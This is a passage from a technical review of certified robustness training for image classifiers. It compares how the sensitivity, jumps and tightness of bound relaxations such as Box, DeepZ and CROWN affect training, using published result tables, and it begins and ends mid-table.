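| Linear layer 5 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1,601 |

The limit for DeepZ and CROWN falls by a factor of about 53, and the limit for CROWN-IBP (R) by a factor of about 32 million. In an appendix, Jovanović and colleagues suggest using the exact degree to rank relaxations, which would place CROWN-IBP (R) between Box and DeepZ. The recount keeps that order, but on this network it raises the ratio of DeepZ's limit to CROWN-IBP (R)'s from 27 under the published limits to 16 million.

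### One unstable neuron or four hundred

In the recount, only unstable neurons add factors to the denominator. A ReLU layer with k unstable neurons multiplies DeepZ's degree by k + 1 and adds k to the degree of CROWN-IBP (R). The published count uses the full width M instead of k whenever a layer has at least one unstable neuron.

The network's ReLU layers actually have 400, 200, 100 and 100 neurons. Using these widths lowers the limits considerably, to 8.2 × 10⁸ for DeepZ and 801 for CROWN-IBP (R), even if every neuron is unstable. If 20 neurons in each layer are unstable, the limits are 194,481 and 81 respectively. If only one is unstable in each layer, they are 16 and 5, while the published limit for DeepZ is still 1.4 × 10¹².

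### High degree with little curvature

Gradient descent follows the tangent, so the practical measure of non-linearity is how far a bound departs from its tangent over one step. The bound's degree predicts this distance poorly. In the chain of two ReLUs, the second ReLU raises the degree of DeepZ's lower bound from 2 to 3, but the bound's distance from its tangent at δ = 0.1 falls from 0.0011 to 0.0005.

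We can calculate exactly how far a single slope λ departs from its tangent. If l and u are linear in δ and the step increases the width u − l by a fraction h, the actual change in λ is the tangent estimate divided by 1 + h. In the chain, a step of δ = 0.1 widens the first neuron's interval from 2 to 2.2, so h is 0.1. The tangent estimate is a fall of 0.025, but λ falls by 0.0227, which is 9% less. If the step widened the interval by 1%, the error would be about 1% of the estimated change.

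All the slopes in CROWN-IBP (R) are of this kind. A bound may contain 1,600 of them, giving it a very high degree, but if a training step changes every width by only 1%, each slope stays close to its tangent. The remaining curvature comes mostly from multiplying the slopes along a path, of which there are only four. In DeepZ and CROWN, the widths in later layers are themselves curved functions of δ, so small departures from linearity can build up with depth. The rate depends on the weights, which the degree does not reflect.

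### The input radius

The degree depends on the radius only through which neurons are unstable. For the first neuron in the chain, with x₀ in [−ε, ε], DeepZ's lower bound is

−(1 + δ)ε/2 + 1/(8(1 + δ)ε)

whenever ε is above 0.5. Its degree is 2 at every such radius. Its second derivative at δ = 0, which would be zero for a straight line, is 1/(4ε). That is almost 0.5 just after the neuron becomes unstable, 0.25 at ε = 1 and 0.05 at ε = 5. At large radii the slope settles near 1/2 and the bound is almost straight again.

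In a deep network, the output bounds can depend on the input radius in a strongly non-linear way. In the earlier estimate for random weights with 400 neurons per layer, DeepZ's half-width took about 18 blocks to grow from 2% to 30% of a neuron's typical value. Making the starting half-width 1% larger makes the half-width after those 18 blocks 10% larger. In the same random networks, Box's average half-width stays proportional to the radius, so it would be 1% larger.

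This growth in non-linearity with depth is real and comes from the same feedback as the width growth. Most of it happens in the last few blocks before the bounds become useless, so a count that multiplies by the same factor at every block can't describe it.

### Kinks and the other layers

The number of straight pieces in a bound, which the degree doesn't count, can grow exponentially with depth. When the input is fixed (ε = 0), every relaxation returns the network's exact output, so all the pieces come from the network itself. Suppose the first layer computes δ and δ − 1/2, and each following layer computes 2r − 4s from the two ReLU outputs r and s, along with the same quantity minus 1/2. For δ between 0 and 1, one ReLU layer turns the straight line into a single peak, and every further ReLU layer doubles the number of peaks. After ten ReLU layers the output has 1,024 straight pieces and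 512 peaks, but its degree is still 1. The degree therefore can't be used to measure the number of local minima.

Moving only the first layer also makes Box look better than it would in training, where all layers change at once and Box's degree rises from 1 to the number of linear layers.

The same change has almost no effect on DeepZ's count. Each block now raises the degree from D to (M + 1)D + 1, so the limit for the five-layer network is still about 2.6 × 10¹⁰. For CROWN-IBP (R), the widths in the kth ReLU layer have degree k, so the limit rises from 1,601 to 4,005 and now grows with the square of the depth. The large differences between relaxations in the recount therefore don't depend on freezing the later layers.

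### The published curves

The direct evidence that DeepZ's bounds curve is a small set of plots by Jovanović and colleagues. The plot at ε = 0.15 follows one output neuron on one image. They describe the image as representative and report similar results at other radii, but they do not quantify the curvature.

The plots at ε = 0.3 cover six certifiably trained networks, one for each relaxation and one for the CROWN-IBP training method. The researchers cite only the Box and hBox networks as showing DeepZ's sensitivity. All six networks have the same layers, so the published formula gives DeepZ the same degree on each, as long as every ReLU layer has an unstable neuron. If DeepZ curves more on some networks than on others, the cause must be the weights or the number of unstable neurons.

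A separate toy experiment shows that DeepZ's landscape can trap gradient descent. The networks have one input, two hidden layers of ten neurons, two outputs, and random integer weights between −4 and 4. The task is to raise the lower bound on one output by changing the first-layer weights. In the published example, DeepZ gets stuck at a local maximum while Box reaches a higher value, even though DeepZ's bound is tighter at every point on the plotted line. The published degree for a network of this shape is at most 600, and the recount gives 121.

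Jovanović and colleagues say they sampled a number of networks and chose the one that best illustrated the behavior, so the example proves that such traps exist but doesn't show how common they are. The network also has only one input and whole-number weights, which makes it very different from an image classifier.

### The training-time plot

Another figure appears to track sensitivity through training. It plots "log sensitivity" for each relaxation on the five-layer MNIST network, at every training step for the first four epochs (passes through the training data) and once per epoch after that. DeepZ's value is high from very early on, which Jovanović and colleagues say explains its poor performance in certified training.

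The plotted quantity is not a measurement of the loss or of the bounds. It is the logarithm of the refined count from the previous section, which leaves out blocks whose ReLUs are all stable, averaged over a batch of images. (The formula here has one factor of 3 too many compared with the researchers' own derivation, which raises the curves for DeepZ and CROWN by about 0.18.)

The figure can show that most ReLU layers contain at least one unstable neuron during training with DeepZ. It can't test whether DeepZ's loss is more curved than Box's, because that assumption is built into the formula used to compute the values. It also can't distinguish one unstable neuron from 400. If each of the four layers had one unstable neuron, the recount would give a degree of 16, or 0.46 on the same logarithmic scale, but the plotted value would be 4.7.

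The panel next to it, on discontinuity, does use measurements. The researchers moved all the weights along the gradient direction, evaluated the loss on a batch of 100 images at 500 points, and looked for steps at least ten times larger than their neighbors. They could have roughly estimated the curvature between the jumps from the same 500 values, but they didn't report an estimate.

### Measurements of the loss during training

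Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, come closer to measuring curvature. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with Box, CROWN-IBP (R) and CAP, which is equivalent to DeepZ. After ten epochs of ordinary training, they raised the radius steadily from 0 to 8/255 over the next 120 epochs. They recorded how much the loss varied in the gradient direction, and the distance and angle between gradients at consecutive training steps.

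The loss varied little under Box throughout training and much more under CAP and CROWN-IBP (R). The gradients were least stable early on for CAP and in the middle of the ramp-up for CROWN-IBP (R). Degree does not explain why CAP's gradients were least stable early, when the radius is smallest.

Over a short step, the change in the gradient is roughly the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, multiplied by the step. This makes it a measure of curvature in the direction that training takes, with all layers moving. But it also grows with the length of the step and includes the sudden changes at kinks. The methods were also measured at different weights, since each followed its own training run. The results are good evidence that training with CAP and CROWN-IBP (R) is rougher than training with Box, but weaker evidence that curvature is the reason.

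Lee and colleagues also derive a limit on the gradient change that, unlike the degree, accounts for the radius and the size of the changes in the bound's coefficients. They write the final bound as a linear function g·x + b of the input. Two of the limit's three terms depend on how g responds to the weights, so both vanish for Box, where g is zero. But Box's entire bound is then in b, and the theorem assumes that the gradient of b changes smoothly. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory can't cover relaxations whose bounds jump. This objection applies to CROWN-IBP (R) but not to DeepZ.

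The most useful test of degree in that paper varies the lower line. Lee and colleagues trained variants of CROWN-IBP (R) that set the lower line's slope to 0 or 1 for each unstable neuron. The loss tended to be smoother when more of the slopes were 0. All the variants keep the same upper line, and a lower slope of 0 or 1 adds nothing to the degree, so both the published formula and the recount give them identical limits. Some variants chose slopes at random, which alone could make successive gradients differ, but others used fixed rules (always 0, always 1, or CROWN's usual choice).

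Later loss curves from Balauca and colleagues show a local minimum under CROWN in one network, along one direction. The researchers don't count local minima in other networks or directions, and jumps in the CROWN loss can create a local minimum without any curvature.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) measures curvature more directly, reporting the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at several radii. These give the curvature in the directions where the loss bends most. Moving the weights in a random direction left the error on attacked images unchanged, while moving them along the most curved direction raised it sharply. The eigenvalues don't carry over to certified losses, but the contrast between directions matters for reading the curves above, because each follows a single line through a space of many thousands of weights.

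## Does sensitivity explain why training with tighter bounds often does worse?

Certified training puts a verifier inside the training loop. For each training image, the verifier bounds the class scores over the whole input box. The usual classification loss is then computed from the worst case these bounds allow, and gradient descent minimizes it. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, and a tighter relaxation brings it closer to that true value. Yet Box, the loosest of the common relaxations, often produces the best networks. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, because we would expect tighter relaxations to do better.

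Jovanović and colleagues trained six networks with each of five relaxations and certified every network with the relaxation that had trained it. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and 8/255 for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. These are the percentages of test images certified:

| Network | Linear layers | Box | hBox | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ | CROWN |
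|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 5 | 74.0 | 57.0 | 70.5 | 64.2 | 57.3 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3 | 86.8 | 83.7 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 5 | 40.4 | 39.6 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 30.2 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 3 | 52.0 | 47.1 | 40.0 | 34.0 | 31.5 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 3 | 28.9 | 23.6 | 27.5 | 24.5 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 24.3 | 22.8 | out of memory |

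Box comes first in every row but one, where CROWN-IBP (R) leads by 0.7 points.

The proposed explanation is that gradient descent struggles when the loss has a high degree or jumps. A loss of high degree can have many local optima and saddle points, where gradient descent gets stuck. Jumps mislead gradient descent because the gradient on one side carries no information about the other. In a toy example, gradient descent on CROWN's bound steps over a jump and finishes at a worse value than it reaches with Box, although CROWN's curve has the higher peak. As with the toy example for DeepZ, the researchers chose this network from a sample because it showed the effect well. Box has neither flaw, while every relaxation that does worse than Box has at least one. hBox has jumps, DeepZ has a high degree, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) have both.

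That fits the table, but so would any other property that sets Box apart from the other four relaxations. To find out whether degree matters, we need comparisons where degree would lead to a different result than those other properties would.

### Better weights that training did not find

hBox is strictly tighter than Box, so it certifies every image that Box certifies on the same network. Jovanović and colleagues point out that, with a perfect optimiser, hBox could therefore never do worse. In fact hBox certifies 74% of the test images on the fully connected MNIST network trained with Box, but only 57% on the one trained with hBox itself. Better weights existed, and training with hBox failed to find them. Degree can't be the reason, because hBox has degree 1. The researchers blame the jumps.

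CROWN certifies 63.5% of the images on the network trained with DeepZ and 57.3% on the one trained with CROWN. On the convolutional MNIST network, the figures are 74% and 70.2%. So training with DeepZ finds better weights for CROWN than training with CROWN does. The two relaxations have the same limit on their degree, but only CROWN's bounds jump, so this comparison also suggests that jumps explain why training with CROWN does worse.

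DeepZ is the only one of the five whose sole proposed flaw is degree, and the check gives no evidence that its training failed to optimise well. None of the other training runs produced an MNIST network on which DeepZ certifies more images at ε = 0.3 than on the network trained with DeepZ. The argument about a perfect optimiser doesn't apply either, since DeepZ is not strictly tighter than Box. Its low score may be due to poor optimisation, or it may be close to the best that DeepZ can certify at this radius.

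Comparing networks of different depths gives weak evidence that degree is not the main obstacle. The published degree limit for DeepZ is about 1.4 × 10¹² on the fully connected network and about 5 × 10⁷ on the convolutional MNIST network, which has two fewer layers. If degree were the main obstacle, DeepZ should trail Box by more on the fully connected network, but it trails by 9.8 points there and by 17 on the convolutional one. On FashionMNIST, the gaps are 5.4 and 18 points. The evidence is weak because the architectures also differ in other ways.

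### The order changes with the radius

The input radius is a better test, because the network can stay the same. These are the results for the fully connected MNIST network at three radii:

| Trained and certified with | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 89.5% | 82.4% | 74.0% |
| hBox | 88.4% | 76.6% | 57.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 90.6% | 80.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepZ | 92.5% | 85.1% | 64.2% |
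| CROWN | 91.6% | 80.6% | 57.3% |

DeepZ beats Box by 3 points at ε = 0.1 and by almost as much at 0.2, but loses by nearly 10 at 0.3. The published degree formula can't explain this reversal because it doesn't contain ε, so for trained networks it usually gives the same limit at all three radii. The number of unstable neurons does grow with the radius, so a finer count might explain more, but Jovanović and colleagues don't report one.

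They do say that the paradox rarely appears at small radii, and they focus on large ones because the differences are clearest there. One exception is the convolutional network on FashionMNIST at ε = 0.1, where Box certifies 72.7% and the next best relaxation 69.9%. However, they reused the MNIST hyperparameters for this dataset, which may have put some of the relaxations at a disadvantage.

The verifier may also account for part of the gap at ε = 0.3. On the convolutional MNIST network, 89.7% of test images withstand a PGD attack after training with Box, and 87.0% after training with DeepZ. This 2.7-point difference is much smaller than the 17-point difference in certified images. DeepZ may be failing to certify many images on which the network trained with it is robust. The true difference in robustness could also be larger than 2.7 points, because an attack can miss adversarial inputs.

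### Seeds, settings and a loosened Box

Box's 74.0% on the fully connected MNIST network is the best of ten runs with different random seeds. The mean is 70.7%, the standard deviation 2.45 points and the worst run 65%. Jovanović and colleagues were able to repeat runs only for Box, so each of the other relaxations has a single result. They say they tuned Box's hyperparameters on the seed that gave 74.0%. Since they tuned the other relaxations as well, those results may also be higher than other seeds would typically give, and it would be unfair to compare them with Box's mean. Still, one run each is not enough to establish Box's 3.5-point lead over CROWN-IBP (R). The evidence is much stronger for the convolutional network, where Box's mean of 86.1% (standard deviation 0.56 points) is more than 10 points above CROWN-IBP (R), CROWN and DeepZ.

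The researchers also repeated the MNIST training with four other weight initialisations, a different penalty on large weights, a doubled and a halved learning rate, plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser, and 10%, 30% and 50% of the training data. They report reaching the same conclusions in every setting. Box comes first in 19 of the 22 comparisons across the two networks. The other three are the fully connected network with the doubled learning rate, where CROWN-IBP (R) certifies 70.3% and Box 61.1%, and the convolutional network with 10% and 50% of the data, where hBox leads by about a point and by 0.3 points respectively.

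These checks make it more credible that Box usually wins at this radius, but they don't vary degree, so they can't show why. Some of the results are hard to explain by the relaxation alone. With Kaiming initialisation, Box drops from 74.0% to 61.7% on the fully connected network, only 1.6 points above DeepZ's 60.1%. The degree formula is the same for every initialisation, so degree alone can't explain that drop.

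Another experiment varies the jumps deliberately. The starting point is Box, made looser in two ways. A continuous version widens every interval by ω at both ends before each ReLU layer. A jumping version widens each end by an amount that climbs from 0 to ω and then drops back, F times per unit. For the same ω, the jumping version is always tighter. These are the average percentages certified over four seeds on the convolutional MNIST network:

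| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 85.4 | 80.0 | 73.4 | 45.4 |
| Jumping, F = 1 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| Jumping, F = 100 | 86.1 | 79.9 | 68.0 | 20.1 |
| Jumping, F = 1,000 | 86.1 | 57.0 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

A network can score 11.3% by giving every image the same label, so those runs learned nothing. Thousands of small jumps do no harm, and a few large ones are worth accepting for tighter bounds, but many large ones make training fail.

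However, the experiment changes the bound's gradient as well as the number of jumps. Between jumps, the widened bound changes 1 + ωF times as fast as the original. With ω = 1 and F = 1,000, each ReLU layer multiplies the gradient by 1,001, while the bound's overall trend stays the same. The jumps in CROWN and hBox don't come with this kind of increase. All the versions have degree 1, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of sensitivity.

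### An account based on smoothness

Lee and colleagues had proposed a different explanation a year earlier, based on how quickly the gradient of the loss changes. Certified training usually raises the radius step by step, so each update follows the gradient at the current radius, while the aim is a low loss L at the final one. They prove that, with a suitable step size, the loss at the final radius falls at least as fast as

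L(new weights) ≤ L(old weights) · (1 − μ cos²φ / (2‖Hu‖)).

Here φ is the angle between the gradients at the current and final radii, u is the direction of the step, H is the Hessian of L, and μ reflects how steep L is relative to its value. The formula guarantees less progress when the curvature ‖Hu‖ along the step is larger.

On this account, tight relaxations do well early and get stuck later. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the loss at the start was 0.85 for CAP (equivalent to DeepZ), 1.20 for CROWN-IBP (R) and 1.64 for Box. The tight methods soon settle on weights that suit a small radius, and then the rough loss keeps them from reaching weights that suit a large one. We would expect them to win at small radii and lose at large ones, and they do. These are the verified errors on a shallow CIFAR-10 network, where lower is better:

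| ε | Box | CROWN-IBP (R) | CAP | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% | 49.42% |
| 4/255 | 62.80% | 64.47% | 61.88% | 61.52% |
| 6/255 | 68.79% | 71.04% | 69.03% | 66.90% |
| 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% | 69.70% |
| 16/255 | 78.26% | 84.42% | 82.07% | 77.87% |

CAP's lead over Box shrinks from 6.9 points to 0.9, and then CAP falls behind. CAP also beats CROWN-IBP (R) at all five radii, although its degree limit is higher. On MNIST, CROWN-IBP (R) beats CAP instead, and at ε = 0.3 the error is 47.85% for CAP, 16.28% for CROWN-IBP (R) and 10.45% for Box.

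Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory can't cover bounds that jump. Their objection concerns a second theorem, which limits how much the gradient can change. The theorem assumes that the predicted class probabilities are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the weights. hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) break this assumption. Strictly speaking, even Box breaks a similar assumption about the gradient of its bounds, because the bounds have kinks. So the theorem is at best a guide to what happens between jumps and kinks. The measurements and the training results don't depend on it.

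The last column of the table is stronger evidence against degree as an explanation. Lee and colleagues designed the method in that column to be both tight and smooth. Like CROWN-IBP (R), it takes its intermediate bounds from Box and uses an upper line of slope λ for every unstable neuron. It differs in the lower lines, whose slopes start at random values between 0 and 1. The method calculates which direction would lower the loss for each slope, then moves the slope all the way to 0 or 1 in that direction. Most end up at 0, which the researchers had found to make the loss smoother.

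Slopes of 0 or 1 don't affect the degree, so the method has the same degree limit as CROWN-IBP (R), and its bounds may still jump when a slope switches. Yet its verified error is lower than Box's in all twelve comparisons, which cover MNIST, SVHN and two CIFAR-10 networks. The figures are single results from the researchers' own implementations, and two of the margins are below one point. But a relaxation that counts as highly sensitive under the published definition can evidently train networks at least as well as Box.

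Mixing relaxations can also help. The CROWN-IBP training method starts with the bounds of CROWN-IBP (R) and gradually moves to those of Box. On the fully connected MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Jovanović and colleagues certified 77.9% of the images with this method and 74.0% with Box. Its inventors attribute its success to the good starting point that tight bounds provide, while Lee and colleagues credit the smoother loss that Box provides later in training. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network, the mixture lowers the verified error from 73.34% to 66.94% at ε = 8/255 but raises it from 46.22% to 52.26% at 2/255, where tightness matters more.

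### Smoothing the loss

If a rough loss is what holds tight relaxations back, smoothing it should help them and do little for Box. Balauca and colleagues tested this with Gaussian Loss Smoothing, which replaces the loss at each set of weights θ with its average over random nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + z)],

where each entry of z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Their theorem covers every loss that satisfies |L(θ)| ≤ β·exp(|θ|^(2−δ)) for some β > 0 and some δ between 0 and 2, so it excludes only losses that grow extremely fast. The smoothed loss is then continuous and infinitely differentiable, even if the original loss is discontinuous. This holds because the gradient of the smoothed loss is E[z·L(θ + z)]/σ², which depends on the original loss's values but not its derivatives. If the weights are bounded, the smoothed loss is also Lipschitz continuous. Smoothing also makes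 each local optimum less sharp, where sharpness is the largest change in the loss within the surrounding region that contains no other local minimum.

The proof of the claim about sharpness is narrower than the rest, because it covers only a single weight, starts from a symmetric minimum and assumes that σ is too small for the surroundings to matter. Removing a local minimum may take a larger σ, which can also shift the minimum we want. On a toy loss with one bad local minimum, σ = 0.25 left it in place, σ = 0.5 removed it and σ = 1 moved the global minimum far away.

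The researchers then plotted the losses of a PGD-trained network with three linear layers as its weights moved along the gradient of CROWN's loss. Without smoothing, the losses of CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) are jagged, CROWN's has a bad local minimum, and Box's is smooth. With smoothing of σ = 10⁻⁶, the minimum is slightly shallower, and with σ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ it is gone. At σ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ the curves are nearly flat, which the researchers consider too much smoothing. Their training runs start at twice that, σ = 10⁻³, so the curves poorly represent the loss landscape during training.

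They could not compute the average exactly, so they tried two approximations. One of them, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), uses only loss values, so it can train with relaxations that have no usable gradient, such as α-CROWN. It draws random changes to the weights, evaluates the loss after adding and after subtracting each one, and moves the weights towards the changes that lowered the loss. It also adjusts σ during training. But with 256 evaluations per step, it explores only 128 directions in a network with about 5,200 weights.

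RGS (randomized gradient smoothing) averages the ordinary gradient over randomly shifted weights, using only two samples per training step. It runs up to 40 times faster than PGPE but doesn't smooth jumps in the way the theorem describes. A step function has zero gradient on both sides of the step, so an average of gradients misses the step. If the loss is a continuous function plus a series of steps, RGS follows only the gradient of the continuous part.

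### What smoothing did for each relaxation

The main comparison uses networks with three linear layers. Balauca and colleagues certified all of them with MN-BAB, a complete verifier, which splits a problem into smaller cases until it can settle it exactly. This separates the quality of the network from the tightness of the relaxation that trained it. The table gives certified accuracy with ordinary gradients, followed by the result with PGPE:

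| | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 91.23 → 87.02 | 77.23 → 74.00 | 37.69 → 34.09 | 25.72 → 21.75 |
| hBox | 88.18 → 90.57 | 57.86 → 70.52 | not tested | not tested |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 88.76 → 90.23 | 70.55 → 71.95 | 35.75 → 37.51 | 22.66 → 21.40 |
| CROWN | 90.04 → 91.53 | 66.69 → 74.28 | 36.72 → 38.95 | 22.97 → 22.19 |

With ordinary gradients, Box gives the best result in every column. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the CROWN-trained network classifies 66.70% of images correctly under attack, and MN-BAB certifies 66.69%, so the network is actually less robust than the Box-trained one. Weak verifiers therefore don't fully explain the paradox.

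With PGPE, CROWN has the best result in every column. At the larger radii, however, it still does worse than Box with ordinary gradients, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 PGPE worsens the results for every relaxation.

The starting point favors the tight relaxations in this comparison. PGPE is so slow that the researchers started from PGD-trained networks, on which Box bounds are extremely loose. Such a network can also have high certified accuracy before PGPE training begins. In a separate test of PGPE with CROWN, training with 256 evaluations per step raised the starting network's certified accuracy from 94.02% to 94.19%.

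RGS gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same initialisation and schedule as ordinary training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it raises CROWN from 90.04% to 91.88% and CROWN-IBP (R) from 88.76% to 90.71%, while Box falls from 91.23% to 90.46%. If the gains came from a benefit of weight noise unrelated to jumps or curvature, Box should have improved as well.

On an even smaller MNIST network, with 1,100 weights, CROWN's certified accuracy is 68.47% with ordinary gradients, 82.66% with RGS and 85.00% with PGPE. Box with ordinary gradients reaches 82.46%. α-CROWN with PGPE reaches 85.15%, only 15 test images more than CROWN with PGPE.

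### Depth helps CROWN

RGS is fast enough for networks with five linear layers, which are also wider. At the smaller radii, the certified accuracies are as follows:

| | Box | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, three layers | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.88% |
| MNIST, 0.1, five layers | 95.82% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, three layers | 37.69% | 36.72% | 41.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, five layers | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% |

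The gain from adding RGS to CROWN training shrinks with depth, from 4.4 points to 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.8 to 1.2 on MNIST, although Balauca and colleagues conclude that the advantage of smoothing grows. The lead of CROWN with RGS over Box does grow with depth, but most of the increase on CIFAR-10 also occurs without smoothing. Ordinary CROWN training trails Box by 1 point with three layers and leads it by almost 8 with five.

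CROWN does better relative to Box in the deeper network. If CROWN's degree limit governed training, we would expect the opposite, because that limit grows exponentially with depth. The researchers' explanation is that looseness builds up from layer to layer, so tighter bounds help more in a deeper network.

Large radii remain difficult for CROWN. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, a five-layer network trained using CROWN with RGS reaches 25.25% certified accuracy, compared with 29.12% for Box. Starting from the Box-trained network raises the CROWN result to 29.25%. The researchers suspect that large radii make many more neurons unstable, and that a network then needs the strong regularisation Box provides before any verifier can certify it. If so, Box does better at large radii partly because it is loose, and making the loss perfectly smooth would not remove its advantage.

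### What smoothing leaves open about degree

The experiments support the general idea that the shape of the loss limits the performance of tight relaxations at small radii. They don't isolate the effect of degree, because smoothing acts on jumps, kinks and curvature together, and every relaxation that improved has jumps. The study omits DeepZ, which would have been the most informative relaxation to smooth because its bounds are continuous but have a high degree.

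hBox comes closest to a test that separates the two. Its degree is 1, so smoothing can't have helped it by reducing the effects of a high degree. Yet hBox gained more from PGPE than any other relaxation in both MNIST columns, including 12.7 points at ε = 0.3. This agrees with the earlier evidence from networks trained with one relaxation and certified with another. Jumps are a plausible cause of part of the paradox, and the case for degree rests mainly on DeepZ's poor results at large radii. Balauca and colleagues themselves say it is unknown whether jumps, non-smoothness and sensitivity are the only causes.

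### Certified training in 2026

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that Box is still the usual choice for computing bounds during training. But the leading methods no longer train on Box bounds alone. One of them, CC-IBP, attacks each image and mixes the attacked image's score differences with Box's bounds on those differences. A weight α sets the proportions, from pure adversarial training at α = 0 to pure Box training at α = 1. A complete verifier then certifies the finished network, taking up to 600 seconds per image, so training no longer has to produce a network that Box itself can certify.

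De Palma adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same size, and trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features as well. The table shows means over six runs of a network with seven layers:

| Dataset and ε | Standard accuracy, CC-IBP | Standard accuracy, with teacher | Certified accuracy, CC-IBP | Certified accuracy, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
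| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

The teachers are hard to certify. The verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 for the teacher and 64.4% for its student. De Palma describes the results as a new state of the art for certified training of ReLU networks.

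Tight relaxations are competitive on smaller networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with RGS reaches 54.91% certified accuracy with five layers, compared with 53.81% for MTL-IBP, another method that mixes attacks with Box bounds. With seven layers, MTL-IBP reaches 63.24%, but Balauca and colleagues found that training with CROWN required too much compute at that size. Even with five layers, their 160-epoch CIFAR-10 schedule takes about 350 GPU-hours with RGS, compared with about three for MTL-IBP and one for Box.

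Differences of a point or two between methods also depend on how carefully each is tuned. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares Box-based methods using multi-objective hyperparameter optimisation, which searches for the best trade-offs between several goals instead of a single best score.

At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all of these ReLU networks do worse than networks designed so that their outputs can never change faster than their inputs. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at such large radii.

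## What can keep sensitivity from compounding?

The degree of DeepZ and CROWN bounds grows with depth because their slopes contain the fraction u/(u − l). A ReLU rule with fixed slopes has no such fraction, so its bounds stay piecewise linear in a first-layer weight shift at any depth. Box and hBox fix both slopes at 0, so their bounds have degree 1. The next step is to look for a tighter rule that also has fixed slopes.

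### Why fixed slopes cause trouble

DeepZ has no jumps because its slope moves smoothly from 0, which is exact for inactive neurons, to 1, which is exact for active ones. A rule with a fixed slope can't match both, so it must either jump somewhere or lose the exact relation for some stable neurons. hBox jumps at l = 0. Box avoids the jump by using constant bounds for active neurons too, which is why its widths grow so fast.

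Fixing the slope at 1 does not solve the problem. The rule x ≤ y ≤ x − l is sound for an unstable neuron, but the ReLU step itself then widens the interval. It turns the input interval [−1, 1] into [−1, 2], while DeepZ gives [−0.5, 1]. Removing this rule's jump at u = 0 means applying the same lines to inactive neurons. A neuron with inputs in [−10, −9], whose true output is always zero, then gets the output interval [−10, 1].

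### Nineteen modified relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues systematically searched for better rules. They combined simple upper and lower lines for unstable, active and inactive neurons, and discarded combinations that were unsound or strictly worse than another. They then added versions that switch between lines, versions that switch gradually, and versions with Box intermediate bounds. This gave 19 modifications, which they used to train the five-layer fully connected and three-layer convolutional MNIST networks at ε = 0.3.

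Eleven of the 19 have fixed slopes and therefore degree 1. The table shows six of them, with Box, hBox and DeepZ for comparison. Tightness is again the area under the certification curve on a normally trained network, and the last two columns give the percentage of test images certified after training.

| Relaxation | Lines for an unstable ReLU | Tightness | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
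| Box | 0 and u | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 0 and u | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 |
| DeepZ | λx and λx − λl | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 |
| DeepZ-Box | 0 and u | 2.07 | 45.4 | 69.0 |
| DeepZ-Diag | x and x − l | 1.38 | 30.4 | 61.0 |
| DeepZ-Switch | one of the two pairs above | 2.37 | 40.8 | 58.2 |
| DeepZ-Diag-C | x and x − l, also if inactive | 0.44 | 17.7 | 14.6 |
| CROWN-0-Tria | 0 and x − l | 1.59 | 18.3 | 18.5 |
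| CROWN-1-Tria | x and u | 1.67 | 18.2 | 17.6 |

The other five certify at most 38.7% on the fully connected network and 56.1% on the convolutional one. All eleven do worse on both networks than the relaxation they came from. Reducing the degree to 1 is not enough, although each of these changes also loosens the bounds, adds jumps, or both.

DeepZ-Box trains much worse than hBox, even though the published description gives both exactly the same lines. The most likely explanation is a difference in implementation. hBox comes from hybrid zonotopes, which store the errors from unstable ReLUs in a separate box and multiply them by absolute weights at each later layer. An ordinary zonotope lets those errors partly cancel. If DeepZ-Box uses an ordinary zonotope, it is a tighter version of hBox with the same degree, and it still trains worse.

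### Removing jumps while keeping the fraction

The remaining eight modifications don't bring the degree down to 1:

| Relaxation | Change | Tightness | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | none | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 |
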